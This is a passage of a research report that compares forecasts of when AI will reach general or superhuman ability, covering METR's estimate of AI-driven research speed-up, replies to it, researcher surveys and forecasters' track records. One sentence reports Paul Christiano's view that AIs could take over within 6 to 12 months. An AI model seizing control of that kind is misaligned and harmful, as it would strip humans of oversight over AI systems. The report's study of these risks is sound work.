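Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19). At five months each, that is 21 months, which puts its arrival in May 2028.

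The result depends heavily on how quickly uplift is growing. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest that it doubles about every three and a half months, after correcting for Mythos being above the trend, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. The current uplift matters less. METR's own study measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who find AI useful were less willing to take part. If the uplift was really 1.2 in August, the same calculation gives May 2029, only a year later than Kokotajlo's answer, because exponential growth soon makes up for a lower starting point.

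Kokotajlo was struck that this method gave similar dates for the Automated Coder to two others, one based on time horizons and one on revenue. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Lifland and Halstead also used their own judgement to adjust the model's output. Halstead thought its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. The upper end of Lifland's interval is 40 years later than Kokotajlo's, although the two use the same model and work in the same small group.

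The August update also changed what the project's dates mean. The fuller text of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the forecasters had not previously been clear about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. From August they forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. Forecasts for the Metaculus "general AI" question, by contrast, have to allow for delays caused by regulators, accidents or a shortage of money. The project's dates should therefore be somewhat earlier than a Metaculus median even when both groups of forecasters agree about the technology, and some of the difference between the project's April and August dates may come from this clarification.

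### METR's estimate and the November forecasts

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It also guessed that AI caused "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues calculated that these figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. This fits a calculation in which the causes of the acceleration multiply, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7. At that pace, AI would advance as much in seven months as it used to in a year. The 1.7 figure looks more exact than it is, because applying the same 80% to METR's full range gives a speed-up between about 1.2 and 2.4.

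A 1.7-fold increase in overall progress is a much larger change than researchers becoming 1.7 times as productive, because AI research also depends on experiments, which take computing power and time. A researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for results.

The estimate surprised the project's forecasters. In August, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. The forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, which is roughly the level at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Until November, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

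They reached the new date in several ways.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the trend in how many research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Continue the trend in how much each extra point on a combined benchmark index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
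| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson in which improvements in software feed on themselves | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the August model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These methods agree more closely than the evidence justifies. Most of them extrapolate a recent trend at Anthropic, so if METR misjudged the acceleration, or if it came from something that won't last, several of the dates would be wrong together. The earliest date also relies on the small minority of simulations in which the model had predicted such a speed-up, and Lifland and colleagues think the model went wrong somewhere but could not firmly conclude where. When they kept only the simulations that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date moved later, because AI's contribution in those simulations was growing more slowly than in a typical one.

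The project gives a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028, so the median date could be in 2027 or later. These figures assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. In the same article, the project calls for an industry-wide pause and hopes that companies and governments will prevent the outcome it forecasts.

### Replies to the November forecasts

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but later became less comfortable with them. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the findings are evidence only about the automation of AI research. The chance of TED-AI before 2028 depends on a further step, in which superhuman AI researchers soon produce AI that is superhuman at everything else. People who expect AGI to take decades usually dispute this step because they think AI will need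 data from other kinds of work, which faster research can't supply.

A company can test a new training method in its own data centre and measure the result within days. Learning to run a nine-month hospital project may require records of many such projects, including failed ones, and someone has to judge why those failed. A superhuman researcher might find a way to learn from much less data. METR's report doesn't show whether it could, so the report gives people who doubted this step before November no reason to stop doubting it. Tadepalli finds the doubt plausible but has not taken a firm position.

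This objection does not affect the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Tadepalli's other objections concern the speed-up. METR found that faster growth in the computing power used to train models explained little of the acceleration, but it did not rule out growth in the computing power used for experiments as a cause. Anthropic had a strong reason to increase experimental computing power, since researchers who work faster can make use of more experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, growing experimental computing power at twice the usual rate multiplies overall progress by 1.24 with no extra help from AI.

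Tadepalli also doubts how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers. In October, staff reported in informal polls on the company's internal chat that the latest AI model let them work 12 times faster. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Under Greenblatt's model, researchers would have to work about seven times faster for AI to speed up overall progress 1.6-fold. Tadepalli calculates that with a sevenfold speedup, Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up the latest AI, and doubts that the researchers would agree.

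OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's staff or computing power they would give up to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 40% of the staff or 30% of the computing power. Tadepalli converts this into researchers working about 1.3 times faster, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%. But GPT-5.2 was already useful for programming, so the benefit over having no AI must be larger. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher, though not by much.

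If Tadepalli's two figures are right, extra experiments contribute a factor of 1.24 and AI contributes 1.12, for a combined factor of about 1.4. That is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 but well below its central estimate of 2. Either progress at Anthropic has accelerated less than METR thinks, or AI is helping more than OpenAI's survey suggests. If progress has accelerated less, the November forecasts lose much of their support.

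Tadepalli's evidence from outside Anthropic is that Google DeepMind's newest public models have roughly caught up after falling behind. If better internal models were already giving their owners a decisive advantage in research, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. This evidence is indirect, because DeepMind could have caught up by spending more, and nobody outside the companies can compare their unreleased models.

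Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with the project about the direction of the change but less about its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Mowshowitz also thinks much of the November change was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress for months.

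Mowshowitz expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to lead quickly to TED-AI, a step Tadepalli leaves open, because the system's owners could use it to build better AIs. If so, there is a serious possibility that all white-collar work will be automated in 2027 or 2028. If the people who doubt that step are right, a Superhuman AI Researcher could still arrive in 2027, but a lack of data could delay the automation of most white-collar work for years.

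Others also moved their dates after METR's report. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress and thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz warns that people use "timelines" for several different events, including the arrival of a capability, its effects in the physical world, and the point when humans can no longer change course. Christiano's and Patel's dates are for different events, so the gap between them doesn't measure their disagreement.

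### Whether "around 2030" still describes the sites

"Around 2030" fairly described the platforms' forecasts in mid-2026. The dashboard's combined median was 2031 in May, and the Metaculus median for "general AI" was November 2030 in July. The phrase would have matched the Metaculus median equally well in February 2025, but would have been about three years too early from October 2025 to February 2026. The May and July 2026 readings predate METR's report, so they don't show how platform forecasters reacted to it. If platform forecasters reacted as the named forecasters did, their dates are now earlier.

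The phrase "around 2030" no longer fits the views of the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters think TED-AI could well arrive before 2028. It is also too narrow for 80,000 Hours. In the site's October 2026 revision of *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, Todd sees a serious argument for AGI by 2030 but puts the chance above 50% only by 2035. Todd extends current trends and expects an AI that can do most virtual jobs by the early 2030s.

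Other Metaculus questions show how little one can conclude about work from the 2030 date. In July 2026, forecasters expected about 28 months between the arrival of weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. Adding 28 months to the "weakly general" median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for "general AI". Adding medians is only approximate, and the superintelligence question had 357 forecasters, compared with about 1,900 for "general AI". Still, the order is odd unless forecasters think a superintelligent AI could exist before any AI has assembled a model Ferrari, as the "general AI" question requires.

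Metaculus also asks what share of Americans will have jobs five years after AGI. The median forecast was 40%, with a middle range of 18 to 56%, compared with an actual share of about 60% in recent years. These forecasters therefore expect many people to be working well after the date that headlines describe as the arrival of AGI. But only 28 people had answered, and the question doesn't directly measure what they think AI will be able to do, because people can keep their jobs after a machine learns to do them better.

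## Comparing the sites with surveys of researchers and expert panels

In May 2026 the AGI Timelines Dashboard had a median forecast of 2031 for AGI. In a LEAP survey that the Forecasting Research Institute finished that month, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. AI researchers who answered ESPAI in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation by 2116. These dates are 16 to 85 years later than the dashboard's, partly because respondents and forecasters disagree about AI and partly because the organisers asked different questions of different people at different times.

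### How researchers' dates have moved since 2016

Almost all of ESPAI's 2023 questions are identical to those in the 2016 and 2022 waves, so the waves can be compared fairly closely (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 people who had published peer-reviewed work in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. The 2022 wave had 738 respondents from two conferences, and widening the pool didn't appear to change opinion much. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but comparing groups can't easily show whether people with strong views about AI's future were more likely to respond.

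Each person received only some of the questions, to keep the survey short. The result for tasks (HLMI) is based on answers from 1,714 people, and the result for occupations (FAOL) is based on answers from 774.

| Wave | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | After 2121 | More than 60 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

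The HLMI date moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the last two surveys. Over the same period, the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance moved only two years earlier, from 2029 to 2027.

Their forecasts for particular tasks also changed little. Both surveys included the same 32 tasks, and the dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 of them moved later. Most of the tasks were less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move, but the date for HLMI still moved much more. Researchers seem to have come to think that AI was advancing faster overall, without greatly changing their estimates of when it would master each skill.

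AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Todd reports that the more than 1,000 respondents gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The 2023 respondents had put this 27 years away, in 2050. The two figures may come from different ways of combining answers, but they don't suggest that researchers had come to expect a solution sooner. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

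### Why tasks and occupations gave such different dates

In all three survey waves, researchers predicted that full automation of labor (FAOL) would come more than 60 years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though automating every task should also automate every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they list several differences between the questions that might have contributed.

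One possible reason for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Researchers who expect a war or an economic collapse to interrupt AI research would therefore give FAOL a later date. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In the averages that Adamczewski calculated, HLMI reaches 80% in 2110, the same year in which FAOL reaches 50%. If disruption were the only cause, respondents would have to see about a 38% chance of a disaster severe enough to delay full automation past 2110, since 62% of 80% is about 50%.

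The order of the questions is a more convincing explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just thought of a very difficult job will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who has thought only about "every task" in the abstract.

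That might make FAOL the more careful answer, because the date for all work depends on the last job to be automated, but the jobs respondents named weaken this argument. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. Many AI researchers apparently thought jobs like their own would last longest, and no category of manual work was in the top five.

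Some respondents may also have given the year when machines will have replaced workers, rather than the year when machines could do their jobs. Sarma and colleagues misread FAOL this way, so a researcher working quickly through a long survey could easily have done the same. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

AI Impacts could test these explanations by asking some respondents the FAOL question without the earlier questions about particular jobs, or by adding the assumption about disruption to both questions. Until someone does, the gap is a reason to distrust both dates. Someone making a claim about "all economically relevant work" could reasonably cite either 2047 or 2116 from the same survey.

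### Asking for years or for probabilities

Grace and colleagues also tested the effect of the answer format. Half the respondents named the years by which an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

Respondents gave three points on the same cumulative curve whether they named years or probabilities, so the two formats should produce similar results. For HLMI, however, those who named years gave a 50% chance within 17 years, or by 2040, while those who gave probabilities reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057. The published date of 2047 comes from weighting the two groups equally.

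In the earlier waves, too, people who gave probabilities implied later dates than people who named years. Nobody knows which format is more accurate. People may find it natural to give a low probability to something dramatic happening within ten years, but may choose a fairly early year when asked when it will have a 10% chance of having happened. Naming a year is also difficult for anyone who thinks the event may never happen. A researcher who gives full automation an 80% chance of ever happening can honestly answer only "never" or an enormous number when asked when it will be 90% likely, which is probably one reason a few respondents entered such extreme figures.

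The format can't explain the 13-year change between 2022 and 2023, because both surveys used both formats. Even the later of the two 2023 results, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 result of 37 years.

### Converting the LEAP forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the eighth wave of LEAP from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, experts gave it a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a median year of 2047.

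Metaculus and the dashboard make no such assumption. To remove it from LEAP's dates, multiply each probability by 80%.

| By the end of | If it happens before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057 | About 62% | About 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Without the assumption, the median is the year when the original curve reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. A straight line between the 50% point in 2050 and the 75% point in 2065 puts that year at about 2057. The same multiplication lowers the superforecasters' probability to 40% by 2047, so their median is also later than the published year.

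The conversion is approximate because the expert with the median probability and the expert with the median date may be different people. If experts who doubt that AGI will come this century also tend to give late dates, multiplying the two medians doesn't give exactly what the middle expert believes. Correcting this would require each expert's individual answers.

The institute's heading gives the median forecast as 2050 but omits the condition stated in the text below it. A site that copied the heading would understate the gap between the experts' forecast and the dashboard's by about seven years.

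The gap between the dashboard and the experts is clearer from their probabilities for the same year than from their medians. The dashboard's curve reached 50% in 2031 and 90% in 2043, so it was probably around 80% by 2039. The experts' converted figure for 2039 was 20%. Their probability for 2030 must be lower, but the published quartiles don't show by how much.

### What panelists forecast when they forecast agreement

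LEAP counts AGI as having arrived only when most of its panelists agree that it has, so they have to forecast one another's opinions as well as the technology. This can make their forecast dates later. An expert might expect a system that meets LEAP's definition to be on sale in 2040, but also expect colleagues to argue for three years about whether it outperforms good lawyers and architects. That expert should answer 2043. The delay could be longer if the evidence is patchy, because the definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation and few panelists know many of those well. Agreement could also come too soon, if an impressive system persuaded the panel before anyone had checked its work in less familiar occupations. A delay seems more likely, but the survey doesn't measure it.

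A similar question caused confusion in LEAP's first wave in 2025. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030. In this scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. A reader objected that the 23% wasn't a probability. The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario (slow, moderate or rapid) as the closest match to reality.

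Two experts could both answer 23% to that question when only one of them gives the rapid scenario a 23% chance. The first might be certain that progress will fall between the moderate and rapid descriptions, so that 23% of the panel chooses "rapid" and the rest choose "moderate". This expert sees no chance that most panelists will choose "rapid". The second might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panelist chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that none does.

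A scenario can also be the closest match without its whole description coming true. If AI outcompeted every software engineer but cured no diseases, "rapid" might still be the best fit of the three.

The institute accepted the criticism and changed both its report and the post. In the corrected version, the average expert predicts that 23% of panelists will say the state of AI most closely resembles the rapid scenario. This wording supersedes any earlier version quoted in a news article or on an aggregation site.

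The AGI question in the eighth wave doesn't have this problem. Panelists gave the chance that more than half the panel will agree, which either happens or doesn't, so 80% is a real probability, though it is best described as a probability of agreement about AGI.

### What economists expect by 2030

Economists may know more than AI researchers about how work is organised, but less about what AI will soon be able to do. A study published in March 2026 compared the forecasts of academic economists with those of AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The economists gave a 14% chance to the study's scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030.

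The median forecast in each of the five groups was that AI would advance substantially by 2030, but that the American economy would grow by only 2.5% a year and the share of people in the labour force would fall slightly, by about as much as population changes alone would cause. Even among employees of AI companies, who see the technology earliest, the median forecast was for modest growth.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three possible paths for the economy up to 2030. In the "extreme" scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by that year, growth rises to 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In the "modest" scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

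These scenarios help show how much the claim about 2030 requires, though they are not forecasts. Even in the extreme scenario, people still do more than half of cognitive work, and the scenario covers only cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed American adults, whose median answers were consistent with the middle scenario, in which GDP rises by 8% by 2030 and employment in cognitive work falls by 4%.

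Someone who forecasts 2.5% growth may still expect powerful AI, because companies might take years to reorganise around machines that could already do most of their work. The LEAP experts' answers are consistent with such a delay. On average, they gave an 11% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to the rise of humans, the top level of a ten-level scale. That is roughly half the chance of AGI by then in the converted forecast, so many of them could expect AGI by 2040 without expecting it to have changed the world that much by then. The economists' 14% is better evidence on AI's abilities than their growth forecast, because it concerns progress in the technology itself.

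### How much each cause can explain

The gap between the LEAP experts' date and the dashboard's is the easiest to examine because both forecasts come from the same month. The gap is 19 years using the published dates and about 26 years after the conversion.

**The date of the survey** matters a great deal for ESPAI, though it explains none of that gap. When Sarma and colleagues contrasted the survey's forecast of 2047 with forecasts from markets and computing trends that centre on the 2030s, the survey was more than two years old. If researchers moved their dates after 2023 as quickly as they had in the previous year, a new survey would be close to the dashboard. Most of the difference between ESPAI and the dashboard would remain if researchers' views on AI in general changed as little as their views on mathematics did by December 2024.

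Both surveys also predate METR's report of November 2026, after which several forecasters Mowshowitz follows moved their dates much earlier. LEAP's panelists might do the same, though they have tended to change their minds slowly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts who answered both times raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on the ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8. Superforecasters moved further, from 7.50 to 7.89.

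Differences in the event being forecast can explain most of the gap. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by 2030 AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80% success. Superforecasters expected this by 2028. Both groups put AGI about two decades after that result. Because the same people answered both questions at the same time, different experts or newer evidence can't explain the two-decade interval. They don't think that doing well on a demanding coding benchmark means being able to do every office job.

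The dashboard's questions involve tests of roughly this kind, so its forecasters could share many of LEAP's views and still forecast an early date. But the difference in the events being forecast probably doesn't explain the whole twenty-year gap. Metaculus's "general AI" question requires expert conversation and assembling a model car as well as programming, and LEAP's panelists might expect those achievements well after the coding result.

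Forecasts also depend on who answers. Experience of AI and skill at forecasting seem to make little difference on the LEAP question, where experts and superforecasters gave median years only three years apart. Whether people chose to forecast AI may matter more. Half of the volunteers in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* expected HLMI by 2030, while ESPAI's researchers, whom AI Impacts had selected because of their publications, gave it a 50% chance by 2047. The volunteers answered about a year later, which could account for part of the 17-year difference.

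Forecasters on Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi self-select in the same way. People who think AGI is sixty years away have little reason to spend time forecasting it, and even less reason to tie up money in a bet on it.

Background makes a difference too. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. Employer may matter even more. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed Anthropic's staff and American adults for *The AI expectations gap*. They found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The second comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because the two groups do different jobs. A programmer and a nurse could hold the same view of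 AI and give opposite answers about their own work. The question about discoveries is the same for everyone, so its 52-point gap is the better measure.

LEAP's question format mostly makes the gap between the experts and the dashboard look smaller. Removing the assumption that AGI comes before 2100 moves the experts' date seven years further from the dashboard's. Panelists also answered with years, and in ESPAI, answers given as years produced much earlier dates than answers given as probabilities. The requirement that the panel agree makes the gap look larger.

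| Cause | Evidence of its size | Effect on the 19-year gap between LEAP and the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the survey | Both dates are from May 2026 | None |
| Event | LEAP experts put AGI 20 years after a coding milestone | Could explain most of it |
| People who answer | 17 years on HLMI between volunteers and published researchers | Could explain a decade or more |
| Assumption that AGI comes before 2100 | Experts' median moves from 2050 to about 2057 | Hides about seven years |
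| Answering with years | 17 years on HLMI in ESPAI | Probably hides some of it |
| Waiting for the panel to agree | Not measured | Probably adds a few years |

These effects overlap, so they can't simply be added together. For instance, the people who volunteer to forecast AI may be those who think a strong benchmark result means AGI is close. In that case, the choice of people and the choice of event are partly the same cause.

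### The disagreement that remains

Forecasters still disagree when the events they are forecasting are similar. Todd expects AI that can do most virtual jobs by the early 2030s, and is also a member of the LEAP panel, whose median expert puts AGI in 2050. LEAP's definition is stricter because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation and requires the panel to agree. But the extra time needed to automate the last few occupations and for the panel to agree seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than fifteen years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's paper on the project, notes that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' statements about imminent superintelligence.

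According to the same paper, however, about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts across all the questions comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half comes from the uncertainty each expert expresses. A median of 2050 can therefore hide both a group who expect AGI much sooner and considerable doubt among those who don't.

Many of the researchers ESPAI surveyed may underestimate how much they disagree with each other. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot". Yet their forecasts for full automation by 2048 range from almost no chance to better than even.

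Much of the remaining disagreement is about what follows from better benchmark scores. Epoch AI notes that wider effects on society may or may not follow, and cites Lifland and Ege Erdil as two people who differ on this kind of question. Lifland's median date for AGI was about 2031 at the time, while Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has publicly argued that AGI is several decades away. People with such different timelines could agree on how well AI will program next year and still disagree about when it could run the hospital's nine-month records project.

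## Checking how forecasters have done on AI so far

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AI will surpass humans at all economically relevant work, because it hasn't happened and most of the forecast dates are still ahead. Older predictions are not encouraging. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala could not tell experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from ones that had already failed. Most of these predictions were informal remarks about a vaguely described event. Today's forecasters give probabilities for events defined by written criteria and may do better, but the evidence on their accuracy comes from easier questions, such as what score a model will get next year or how much AI companies will earn.

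### What Metaculus's record shows

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Someone can be well calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

The Brier score rewards both. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

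In 2023 Metaculus examined its own record on AI. On 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.207, where lower is better. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a probability of *p* can expect a score of *p*(1 − *p*), so the community did about as well as a calibrated forecaster who is roughly 70% sure of every answer. That is better than guessing, though a critic who had looked at fewer questions called the record "near chance". The sample is too small to show whether the community is well calibrated. In a simulation, even a perfectly calibrated community scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

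The community did better on 88 questions that asked for a number or a date, scoring 0.096 on a related measure, against 0.172 for a flat curve. It was overconfident on the questions it got most wrong.

This record is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts are for a date years away. Many of the questions concern funding, laws or company strategy, and Metaculus accepts that a good overall record doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast on any particular question. Most also resolved fairly soon after people answered them. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions, on any subject, with a forecast from five years before they resolved. The forecasting writer niplav found almost no information about long-range accuracy, partly because people often state such forecasts too vaguely to judge.

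### The 2022 tournament

The longest-range test with published results is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, first alone and then in teams, and wrote out their reasons (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

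By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
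| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages are 9.7% for the superforecasters and 24.6% for the experts. Both groups expected too much progress on clean energy, so their caution about AI did not extend to technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

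Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters didn't beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. People who did well on the short-range questions also didn't share a particular view about long-term risks, so readers can't use their scores to decide whose view of the distant future to trust.

The tournament's AGI forecasts are now mostly of historical interest. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and about 21% by 2050. The AI experts, of whom there were only five, gave 9% by 2030. These questions are still open, so the misses on benchmarks don't prove the 1% wrong, though few forecasters would defend it today.

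The superforecasters' median date was 2060 for an AI that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace all human labour, or would transform the world as much as that. As with the dashboard's questions, the date they gave for the tests did not show what they expected for work. Their answers were not entirely consistent. About 26% of them put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072.

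### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter and social media posts, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the actual results.

| Measure | When they forecast | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
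|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
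| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Some forecasters had an advantage on the benchmarks because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%.

The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the three companies' actual total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The bolder forecasters expected revenue to triple, which would have brought it to only $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure, but it grew almost fivefold.

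The forecasters also underestimated how much AI would help people make weapons. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and it did. Many had not expected models to give beginners so much useful help, though they had correctly argued that models would struggle to invent new threats.

People who expected HLMI after 2030 were slightly more accurate than people who expected it by then, but the difference could be due to chance. An accurate forecast of next year's benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the same person's date for AGI is right.

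In October 2026, Todd scored a longer series of forecasts, including some that Todd had made for the LEAP panel, and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
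| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most of the panel's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The benchmark's problems keep changing, so the institute's 33% and Todd's 53% may come from different problem sets. On either figure, the forecast for 2030 was about five years too late.

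Todd gives two reasons for predicting too little progress. First, AI had been improving faster since 2024, but Todd assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd expected benchmark scores to rise in a straight line, but they usually follow an S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Scores can therefore stay near zero for years and then rise to near the maximum within a year.

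Todd's median forecast for revenue at the leading companies by the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which now looks too high rather than too low. Todd also chose which forecasts to write about and grade, so the table is a better guide to the direction of people's errors than to their frequency.

### Mathematics

The largest gap between forecast and result is in mathematics. Researchers surveyed in the December 2024 round of ESPAI predicted that AI would solve a problem like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's computer-checked solution to one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than predicted.

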